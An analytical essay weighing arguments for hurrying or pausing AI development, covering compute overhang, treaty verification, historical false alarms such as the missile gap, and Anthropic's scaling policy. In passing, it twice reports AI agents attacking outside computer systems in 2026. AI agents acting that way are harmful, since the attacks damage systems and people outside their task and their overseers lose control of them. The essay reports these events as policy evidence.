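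Yudkowsky and Soares reject that case for other reasons. They expect threshold effects, in which a small gain in intelligence has enormous consequences, so on their view hurrying cannot guarantee a gradual takeoff. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand copies run on the same hardware. And if training takes more compute than running the finished model, the end of training frees chips for many copies, even with no pause.

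They also doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter AIs would teach people how to build a safe one. People can learn from weaker models that a danger exists. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents helped persuade Dario Amodei that AI companies should slow down. But learning how to remove the danger takes research, and at full speed a new model may arrive before researchers understand the last one.

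### The case for regulating sooner

People who want to regulate AI soon often base their proposals on the same stock of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both treat compute as a good point of control because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and few companies make the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but chips that report their own location would need more technical work.

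The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on this control. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders bill, and monitors those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

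Better methods would undermine that limit. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and less than one chip after three to stay equally strict. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence as well, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to control everyone who could run it.

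Ordinary computers are a more distant problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a secret project that would need 5% to 10% of all the world's computers, which no government could gather unnoticed. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, the *AI 2040* plan would cap sales, redesign the chips so they could not train AI, or both.

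MacAskill and Moorhouse give a different reason to act early. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and speeds up its own improvement, to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the events of the 20th century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human institutions would not speed up to match. During the COVID pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on a vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

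MacAskill and Moorhouse think that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems, but that some solutions are feasible only if people start on them before the explosion. Their examples are agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow institutions. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while every country fears it might lose, because a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to sign.

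Acting early also has a drawback, because lawmakers may not yet know what to regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed safety laws might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency rules instead. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to require testing and to let the government block dangerous models, and he worried that policy was at least a year behind.

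### How long an agreement could last

A pause that governments have already agreed to can also become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their compute doubles every six months. One starts six months ahead. If the other secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year, it would need only 8.6 months because it would have more compute, and after two years, only 5.7. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

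More intensive inspections can make up for the lost time, but eventually they cost more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, this happens after almost 19 months.

| Change to the example | Both countries gain from the agreement until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
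| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The second country has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

The months depend on invented values for what each country would gain or lose, so they are not forecasts. But they give a reason to doubt the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, from 2035 to 2040. An agreement that also froze the number and quality of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

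An agreement that is unsustainable at first can become sustainable later. Gan also tests the much higher risks of the underlying takeoff model, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat more credible. At the original inspection cost, the agreement becomes sustainable only after about six months and stops being so after about ten.

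### The same five premises

The case for regulating soon is a closing-window argument, so it needs the same five premises. The claim that the window is closing is most convincing for finding and counting chips, which would become harder as more people owned enough of them to matter. Regulation as a whole is less fragile, because a government that had lost track of small clusters could still license the largest developers and punish negligent ones.

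Timing is the weakest premise, because the treaty's supporters give a rate of change but no date. If the computation needed to train a given system falls threefold each year, a dangerous system that would take 10^27 operations today would come under the treaty's upper limit in a little over six years, and one that would take 10^25 in about two. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which level of training is dangerous, and argue that this uncertainty is a reason to set strict limits early. It may be, but people who want to build AI quickly could also argue that an unknown deadline is a reason to hurry.

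The deadline that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse is the start of the intelligence explosion. If forecasts that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027 are right, little time remains. But slowing AI down would postpone that deadline and give institutions longer to prepare, though it would not stop chips from spreading unless it covered them too.

Hardware is less permanent than knowledge. Nobody can make the world forget a published algorithm, but chips wear out, and governments that controlled the factories could decide who received the replacements. Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence.

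The trade-off depends on what regulators do. A register of large chip clusters adds hardly any risk to the transition, and governments could abolish it if it proved useless. A worldwide ban on research could waste years of valuable work or become permanent. Rushing AI to avoid an overhang is harder to undo than either, because nobody can count on reversing the creation of a superintelligent system.

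Governments also have alternatives to imposing strict limits now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy can make later inspections cheaper and less of a threat to national security. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The urgent tasks in their case are therefore locating the chips and developing ways to inspect them, and governments can begin both before they agree on how much AI to allow.

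## How earlier claims that time was running out fared

Governments have often hurried because they thought they would soon lose a chance, and historians can now check many of those judgments. Most of the evidence concerns war and weapons. Political scientists say a country has a window when it is strong relative to a rival but expects to weaken. They call a fading chance to attack a window of opportunity and a growing exposure to attack a window of vulnerability.

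### Countries that expected to weaken

Van Evera (1999) argues in *Causes of War* that closing windows make war more likely. A country that expects to decline, and to fight sooner or later, would rather fight now. It also bargains more recklessly, cuts negotiations short and puts little value on agreements, because a rival that grows stronger can break them. The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018) applies the same idea to countries that have peaked after a long rise. Their leaders may act rashly when they can no longer deliver the glory they promised.

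Van Evera surveyed thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the 1991 Gulf War, and tested the theory on three well-documented cases: Japan in 1940 and 1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954.

In 1941 Japan was right that its position against the United States was worsening, but it was wrong to hurry into war. Its naval planners thought they had a chance of winning if their fleet was at least half the size of the American one. They expected the ratio to be 70% in late 1941, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. An American embargo had also left Japan with two years of oil at most. At the end of October 1941, two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Prime Minister Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. As far as Van Evera can tell, the leaders' conferences never seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against a country with ten times its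 industrial power. Of the five premises, closure and timing held, but the trade-off was disastrous.

Between 1950 and 1954, US defence spending rose from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion a year, which gave the country a large but temporary advantage over the Soviet Union. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether "our duty to future generations" required the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose, but it never started one. Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He explains it partly by how much harm American leaders expected a war to do, and partly by their belief that the Soviet Union would catch up with the United States but not overtake it.

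In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Lebow asked whether countries with a clear military advantage used it. He looked at Germany and Russia from 1905 to 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, and the Soviet Union and China. In each case the stronger country held back for years. Germany's best chance came in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home, but Germany didn't attack until 1914. Lebow argued that leaders hold back because they care about the absolute losses from a war as well as the odds of winning it, and because they are reluctant to take responsibility for starting one.

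The two scholars disagree less than it seems, because they chose their cases differently. A study of wars will find many leaders who said that time was running out, but many leaders also let an advantage pass, as a study of periods of advantage will show. Van Evera openly breaks the usual rule that a study of the causes of war should include cases of peace. His evidence is therefore better for showing how fear of a closing window affects a government than for showing how often it leads to war.

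Van Evera's most useful finding here is that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", as he puts it in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes. *Causes of War* names ten windows that were unreal or too small to reward an attack, including those of the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. It names only three that paid off, those of Japan against Russia in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. Three out of thirteen is not a reliable success rate, because all thirteen windows led to war, and a government that used its advantage to get a good settlement wouldn't appear on the list. Still, the governments that misjudged their windows had intelligence services and strong reasons to get the answer right.

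Haste also worsened the judgment of people who thought time was running out. In 1812 the United States went to war with Britain, partly to exploit Britain's struggle with Napoleon, just as Britain was about to concede the main American demand. During the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air attack on the Soviet missiles. It took them until about the fourth day to work out the blockade that he chose instead.

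Sometimes the window really was closing but would soon reopen. In *How History Lessons Could Deter Iranian Aggression*, Zakaria (2012) recalls that many people in Washington said in March 2003 that the United States could not wait for nuclear inspectors to finish their work in Iraq, because by June and July it would be too hot to send in troops. The weather would have cooled by autumn. After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons that had supposedly made it urgent.

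### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year before, and the German army started a uranium project that autumn. If Germany had got the bomb first, it might have won the war.

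Germany never made a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that one would come too late to affect the war, and the physicists carried on with a modest programme aimed mainly at a reactor. The Americans didn't know this, and that year they set up the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

In November 1944, Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the advancing Allied armies, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the leading German physicists. They showed that Germany still had no working reactor, whereas Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had one running in December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, was convinced that there was no German bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. He got it in April 1945, when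 Alsos found the German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch and learned that it had never sustained a chain reaction.

By then the project no longer depended on its original purpose. The United States was still fighting Japan, and many scientists thought the bomb would save American lives there. Others wanted to find out whether it would work. If the project had stopped, officials would have had to explain to Congress why they had spent a huge sum without producing a bomb. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

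Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In March 1944, by his account, he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure did little to make them ask whether their own reasons still held. Szilard turned against using the bomb, and in July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists on the project petitioned President Truman not to drop it on Japan without first making the surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them.

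The decision to start the atomic bomb project was much easier to defend than the later failure to reconsider it. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and the harm from being second might have been enormous. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that the Allies had no competitor, but no one with the power to slow the project had promised to do so in that case.

The hurry also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed it the design of the plutonium bomb, and it tested a close copy in August 1949. The Americans, who had overestimated Germany's progress, underestimated the Soviet Union's. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before the analysts had heard about it, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The German case therefore doesn't show that rivals are always further behind than they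 seem.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months later. Many Americans expected a few dangerous years in which Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground before the United States had enough missiles of its own. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

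The estimate described what Soviet factories could produce, because the Americans had little evidence of what the factories were actually producing. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped in May 1960 after the Soviets shot one down. Satellites began to photograph the rest that August. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The Soviet leadership had decided to build few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design.

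The United States meanwhile had several dozen ICBMs and at least 80 missiles on submarines, as well as a much larger bomber force. Kennedy had sped up the missile programmes in early 1961, and they kept growing after the gap disappeared. By 1967 the country had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said that year that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Some of this spending probably made war less likely, since an enemy could not easily find the submarines and so had less to gain by striking first. That reason for building submarines would have applied even without a missile gap.

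The buildup gave Soviet leaders a real reason to fear what the Americans had feared. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States had nuclear superiority and knew it. Van Evera traces the Cuban missile crisis to this discovery, arguing that Soviet leaders worried the Americans might use their advantage to subjugate them. Former Soviet officials who met their American counterparts in 1987 said that Khrushchev wanted both to defend Cuba from invasion and to make up for Soviet weakness, but they disagreed about which mattered more. On either account, the Americans' mistaken belief in a window helped to create a real one for the Soviets.

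A similar fear returned in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed new missiles that seemed able to destroy American ones in their silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reported that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, expected five to seven dangerous years. A later study, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), found that the United States had seriously overestimated the new missiles and that this window had never existed either. It attributed the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the sense of vulnerability.

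### A chance that did pass

The Moon landings are a much better example for people who want to hurry. Kennedy proposed in May 1961 that the United States land a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and it did so in July 1969. Support was already fading by then. NASA's budget had peaked in 1966, and in 1968 the agency stopped ordering new Saturn V rockets, the only ones that could carry people to the Moon. In 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings. Twelve people walked on the Moon, the last in December 1972, and nobody else did in the next fifty years.

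If the Moon programme had run five years late, it might well have lost its chance at a landing, because its most expensive years would have come just as Congress was losing interest. Missions that NASA had scheduled for later were cancelled. No other country carried on, and the Soviet Union abandoned its own Moon rocket in the mid-1970s after four failed launches. The window stayed closed to everyone for half a century, though no law of nature or shortage of materials had closed it.

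Apollo is a limited guide to AI. It depended on one government's wish to beat one rival, and that reason ended when it succeeded. It also had no paying customers, whereas AI companies have many. Speed may have helped to close the window, because the designs NASA chose to meet the deadline were very expensive to keep flying. Haste also did more direct harm. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and no American crew flew for the next 21 months.

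Industrial knowledge can lapse too. American factories stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, in 1989. When the government wanted more in 2000, few records of the process existed and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers took about eight years to make the material properly again, partly because their cleaner ingredients lacked an impurity that the old process had depended on. The loss was serious for a weapons programme, but it lasted years rather than centuries, and work resumed once someone was willing to pay for it. People stayed away from the Moon for so long mostly because nobody would fund a return.

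### Using these cases for AI

In a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl drew lessons for AI from the bomb and the missile gap. They argued that the United States had twice raced against an opponent who was not really racing, and that policymakers should be wary when people announce a new arms race. Belfield made a similar case to people worried about AI risk, citing Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who had believed in the missile gap. Both were clever, well-meaning people who came to regret work they had done out of fear of a rival. Szilard had helped start the bomb project, and Ellsberg had helped draw up plans for nuclear war.

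One objection is that today's competition is easier to see. Anyone can test a Chinese model on the day its developer releases it, and Chinese companies say openly that they want to catch up. The Allies, by contrast, had to reconstruct the German project from captured papers. But public releases and statements reveal little about the models that companies keep to themselves, or about what a government would do if it thought it could get ahead. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objects to the comparison on other grounds. He argued in 2021 that AI is a general-purpose technology and that military spending on it was too small to count as an arms race, though he thought competition could still lead countries to neglect safety.

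A defender of haste can accept this history and still argue that hurrying is justified. On this view, the Allies were right to spend $2 billion on a bomb project to guard against a danger that turned out to be unreal, because a German monopoly on the bomb could have been a catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends on the downside of hurrying. A small chance that the window is real may be reason enough to hurry if doing so costs only money, but it may not be if hurrying towards transformative AI adds several percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

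These cases are too few to show how often such claims are true, and they aren't a representative sample, since people remember the missile gap because it was embarrassing and Apollo because it succeeded. Nearly all the false alarms also concerned a window for one actor, where secrecy and hostility make exaggeration easy. A claim that humanity is running out of some resource may be easier to check, so a poor record in judging rivals doesn't prove that such a claim is wrong.

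Even so, roughly discounting each claim is better than taking it at face value. Suppose someone warns of a 2% yearly chance of permanent closure, and the warning has a one in four chance of being right and is otherwise baseless. In the earlier example, where the transition risk starts at 30% and falls by about 10% a year, the best wait is then about 19 years, compared with 5.5 years if the warning were certainly right and 34 if it were certainly wrong. So a warning that is probably false can bring the best date forward by 15 years and still not justify launching now.

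## How to tell a reason from an excuse

Discounting warnings of a closing window because earlier ones were false alarms treats every speaker alike, but some speakers had decided to hurry before they found the argument. They may be using it to defend that decision, which is a separate question from whether the argument is sound. A company that profits from speed can still be right that a war would destroy the chip factories, just as someone with nothing to gain can get the arithmetic wrong.

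A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from the warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some window will close within ten years, and then a forecaster warns that it will. If the forecaster would give this warning in 80% of cases where the window was closing and 20% of cases where it was not, the listener should now put the chance at about 31%. If the forecaster would give the warning in any case, the listener should stay at 10%, and not go lower, because a biased warning is not evidence that the window is open. The listener should then ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. Ignoring people with a stake in the answer would mean losing useful information, since many of those who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

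### Five tests

1. Does the speaker name the condition that will lapse, a date and a probability?
2. Has the deadline moved when the evidence changed?
3. Would the speaker slow down if the window proved to be open?
4. Does the speaker count the risk that haste adds?
5. Has the speaker looked for cheaper ways to keep the window open?

These tests are useful because people who follow the evidence should pass them more often than people who are defending a decision. Someone who says the window will close "soon" can repeat the claim every year, but others can score a forecast such as a 30% chance of a worldwide ban by 2035 alongside the speaker's other forecasts. The timing premise also needs this kind of forecast.

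Good news should sometimes push a deadline back. If the deadline only moves closer, or always stays a few years away, something other than evidence is setting it. For example, American missile programmes kept growing after the missile gap had disappeared. The AI Futures Project did better in 2026, when its forecasters changed their minds about the pace of progress and published the evidence that had persuaded them.

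Anyone can promise to slow down if the window turns out to be open, but the promise is more credible if they make it in advance and in writing, and let someone else judge whether the window is open. Conduct is better evidence than promises, so OpenAI's pursuit of more chips counted against its claim that it was hurrying to avoid an overhang.

An argument for hurrying has to weigh the probability that the window will close against the risk of the transition itself. In the earlier example with a 30% transition risk, an immediate launch made sense only if the hazard of permanent closure exceeded about 4% a year, and that threshold depends on the transition risk. People who have already chosen to hurry have a motive to leave the transition risk out. Japan's leaders in 1941, for example, knew how fast their window was closing but hardly discussed whether they could win the war.

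People who fear losing something usually look for ways to protect it. Someone who wants speed for the sake of money or prestige won't welcome an easy way to keep the window open, because it removes their stated reason to hurry. If someone who cites a closing window shows little interest in keeping it open, that suggests the window is an excuse.

Some of these tests are much easier to fake than others. Suppose that half of all speakers follow the evidence and half are defending a choice. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would name a date, then a speaker who names one is 60% likely to be following the evidence, and a speaker who doesn't is 20% likely to be. Now suppose that 40% of the first group and 5% of the second would slow down to their own disadvantage. A speaker who does is 89% likely to be following the evidence, and a speaker who doesn't is still 39% likely to be. Refusing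 to name a date should therefore count heavily against a speaker, and slowing down to their own disadvantage should count heavily in their favour.

### Cheaper ways to keep a window open

| Measure | Closure it guards against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An end date for any pause | A temporary halt that becomes permanent | The pause may end before AI is safe |
| Release conditions for any pause | The same | Nobody may be able to meet them |
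| Pay for research teams during a pause | Loss of skills | The teams could quickly restart forbidden work |
| Orders that keep chip factories busy | Loss of industrial knowledge | Unused AI chips could pile up |
| Chip factories in more countries | A war over Taiwan | High cost, and more places to inspect |
| An international agreement on pace | One country's loss of its lead | Inspections, and the chance of a lasting worldwide ban |

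An end date is very easy to write into a law, and it forces supporters of the halt to win another vote to keep it. The US Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But end dates don't always make a measure temporary. Congress passed Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, with a time limit in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

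Even an imperfect end date could be very valuable. In the earlier example, a long halt has a 50% chance of starting within 20 years. If half of such halts never end, the best wait is 7 years and the overall chance of success is about 75%. If end dates reduced that share to one in ten, the best wait would be 19 years and the chance of success about 88%.

Release conditions guard against lifting a halt too early, but someone has to be able to meet them. The biologists who halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 could meet theirs by agreeing on precautions at a conference. If the condition were proof that a superintelligent system was harmless, the halt might never end. Legislators could set a date on which a halt would lapse unless they voted to renew it, and list tests that would end it sooner.

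Matthew Barnett prefers measures that don't stop development. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he suggests requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and to get a licence before deploying powerful systems. Insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and officials could make a licence so hard to get that it worked as a ban. But a company that had to pay for the risks it created would have a reason to reduce them.

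Preserving researchers' skills would be fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research towards superintelligence. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, or about 1.4% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. If they worked on safety during the pause, they would also reduce the transition risk.

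Chip factories are more expensive. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion in subsidies to build them in the United States, about 5% of the same companies' planned investment for 2026. During a pause, governments could keep factories running by ordering ordinary computer chips, which would preserve engineers' skills without adding to an overhang.

An international agreement would give rivals less reason to race, but it could also create the worldwide prohibition that Bostrom fears most. An end date therefore matters more in a treaty than in a national law, which foreign competition would probably undermine anyway.

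Hurrying does not seem to be the only way to protect chips and skills, since governments can do so for much less than the industry already spends. It is more plausible that hurrying is the only way to avoid a permanent ban, because even if legislators gave a ban an end date, they could later remove it.

### Hanson and Barnett

Robin Hanson does well on the tests that an excuse would most likely fail. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he names a condition, estimates when it will lapse and publishes a formula that anyone can run with different numbers. He says he looks forward to more careful analyses, although he doubts they would change the answer much. Critics can use his formula against his conclusion, because by that formula a ten-year halt would lose only about 1.4 years' worth of innovation out of 73.

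Hanson's post reads like an incomplete argument for haste, not a defence of something he had already decided to do. He gives no probabilities and doesn't weigh the danger of building AI faster. His only comment on alternatives is that policy has done little to promote innovation. One reader replied that better institutional support could produce more innovation even from a population a tenth of today's size.

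Barnett's essay does well too. He defines the kind of ban he fears and gives it a 10% to 50% chance, though that range is wide and has no date. He would change his mind if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, agreeing that even a global police state would be better. He thinks the transition risk is fairly low, partly because GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, seemed to understand most of ordinary morality, but he doesn't put a number on it.

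Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data and simulated workplaces to help AI automate the whole economy. He now has a financial interest in rapid progress, which is a reason to look harder at what he says today. It can't explain his 2023 essay, because he didn't have that interest when he wrote it. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with the founders but thinks their decision to start the company followed from their beliefs, including that AGI is relatively far off and that its problems will be easy to solve.

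Mechanize's published view is hard to reconcile with a closing window. *The future of AI is already written* holds that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, so bans "only delay the inevitable". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. If Mechanize is right, though, no ban could last forever, and the impersonal case for haste loses its premise that the loss could be permanent. Barnett can still object that a delay of decades would harm people alive today, and he never thought a permanent ban was likely. But nobody can consistently argue for haste by claiming both that AI is inevitable and that humanity may lose it forever.

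### Anthropic

Anthropic is a harder case because it warns about AI, builds it and profits from it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in its original 2023 safety policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

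Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a closing window for one actor as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The think tank RAND had judged one such safeguard, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

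In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They published the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement soon had over 1,000 signatories, including Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause.

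*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a charge about motive, and the share sale makes it worth investigating. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's argument is wrong, since a pause by a careful developer might give a careless one the lead even if the careful one is also getting rich. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a rival developer.

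The tests give a mixed result. Anthropic states the condition clearly but gives no date or probability for it. It says only that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic loosened its commitments in February, citing slow government action, but called for a slower pace in September after AI began to advance much faster. The timing of the February change proves little about its motive. Anthropic made the change before its models reached the levels at which the old rules would have been hardest to follow, which is when a company looking for an excuse would have acted, but so would an honest one that had found the rules unworkable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that dropping a commitment openly shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone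 at the company, adds that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or has doubled the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

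This commitment may soon matter. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's share filing, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is clear, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. With rivals only months behind, it could honestly conclude that the commitment never applies.

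In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Giving up sales less than two weeks after going public is better evidence of sincerity than a promise. The pause does less to slow the race, because it doesn't by itself stop the company from using new models for its own research.

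Anthropic's argument is weakest in how it accounts for the risk of its own haste. Its chief executive, Amodei, says the company can pull others towards better safety more strongly when it leads, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate either effect. He also admits that the company's example still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses against him because it leaves less reason to lead.

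Anthropic has a better record on seeking alternatives to racing. Amodei has proposed legislation, outside evaluators and talks with China, all of which could reduce the pressure to race. The Future of Life Institute objects that Anthropic refused to support a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Nate Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res 2026), says AI company leaders use the claim that they can race more safely than their competitors as an excuse. He thinks anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters at least as much as its safety research.

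The evidence doesn't support calling Anthropic's argument a mere excuse. But the company has not given the numbers that would justify its haste, and outsiders can't easily check the promise that would best show its sincerity.

### People who want a halt

Advocates of a halt also say that time is short, so the same tests apply to them. Campaign groups have an interest in saying so too, because donors and journalists pay more attention when a danger seems close.

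The Future of Life Institute says the pursuit of self-improving AI will "rapidly" create systems that people can't control, but gives no date or probability of its own. The only probability in its statement comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is more persuasive than the same figure from a campaigner because admitting it might harm his employer.

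The institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers built many such systems, and no global catastrophe had followed by December 2026. The letter didn't predict one by then, so this doesn't refute it, and AI agents did attack outside computer systems in 2026. But people who thought those models too dangerous to train should explain how the years since have changed their estimates of the danger.

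For someone who wants a halt, the question about slowing down becomes whether they would let development resume if AI proved controllable. One participant in the debate over Barnett's essay said he would allow specific kinds of AI once experts had concluded that they were safe, and would keep strict limits on the rest. He also argued that the world needs a way to stop AI and won't be able to build one later. If he is right, governments have a good reason to prepare inspections and legal powers now, but not yet a reason to use them, since they can make these preparations without halting development.

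People who advocate a halt also need to consider its risks, including a permanent ban and an overhang. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improving AI and push for a law that makes its competitors do the same. In its statement, the institute doesn't discuss what would happen if Anthropic stopped and the law never passed, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

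### When many people judge separately

Even if everyone is sincere, the person with the most alarming estimate tends to act first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can start a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the project's value with some random error, and the project goes ahead if a single member thinks it is worthwhile.

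Let V be the true value of a harmful project, so that V is negative, and let N be the number of people who could start it. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, the chance that someone goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would start the project 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because whether the project starts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high.

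A closing window creates the same problem. Suppose hurrying would be justified only if the chance of the window closing were above 4% a year, and the true figure is 1%. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly estimating it above 4%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them hurries. Real developers read many of the same forecasts, so their errors are correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one makes the mistake but more likely that they all do.

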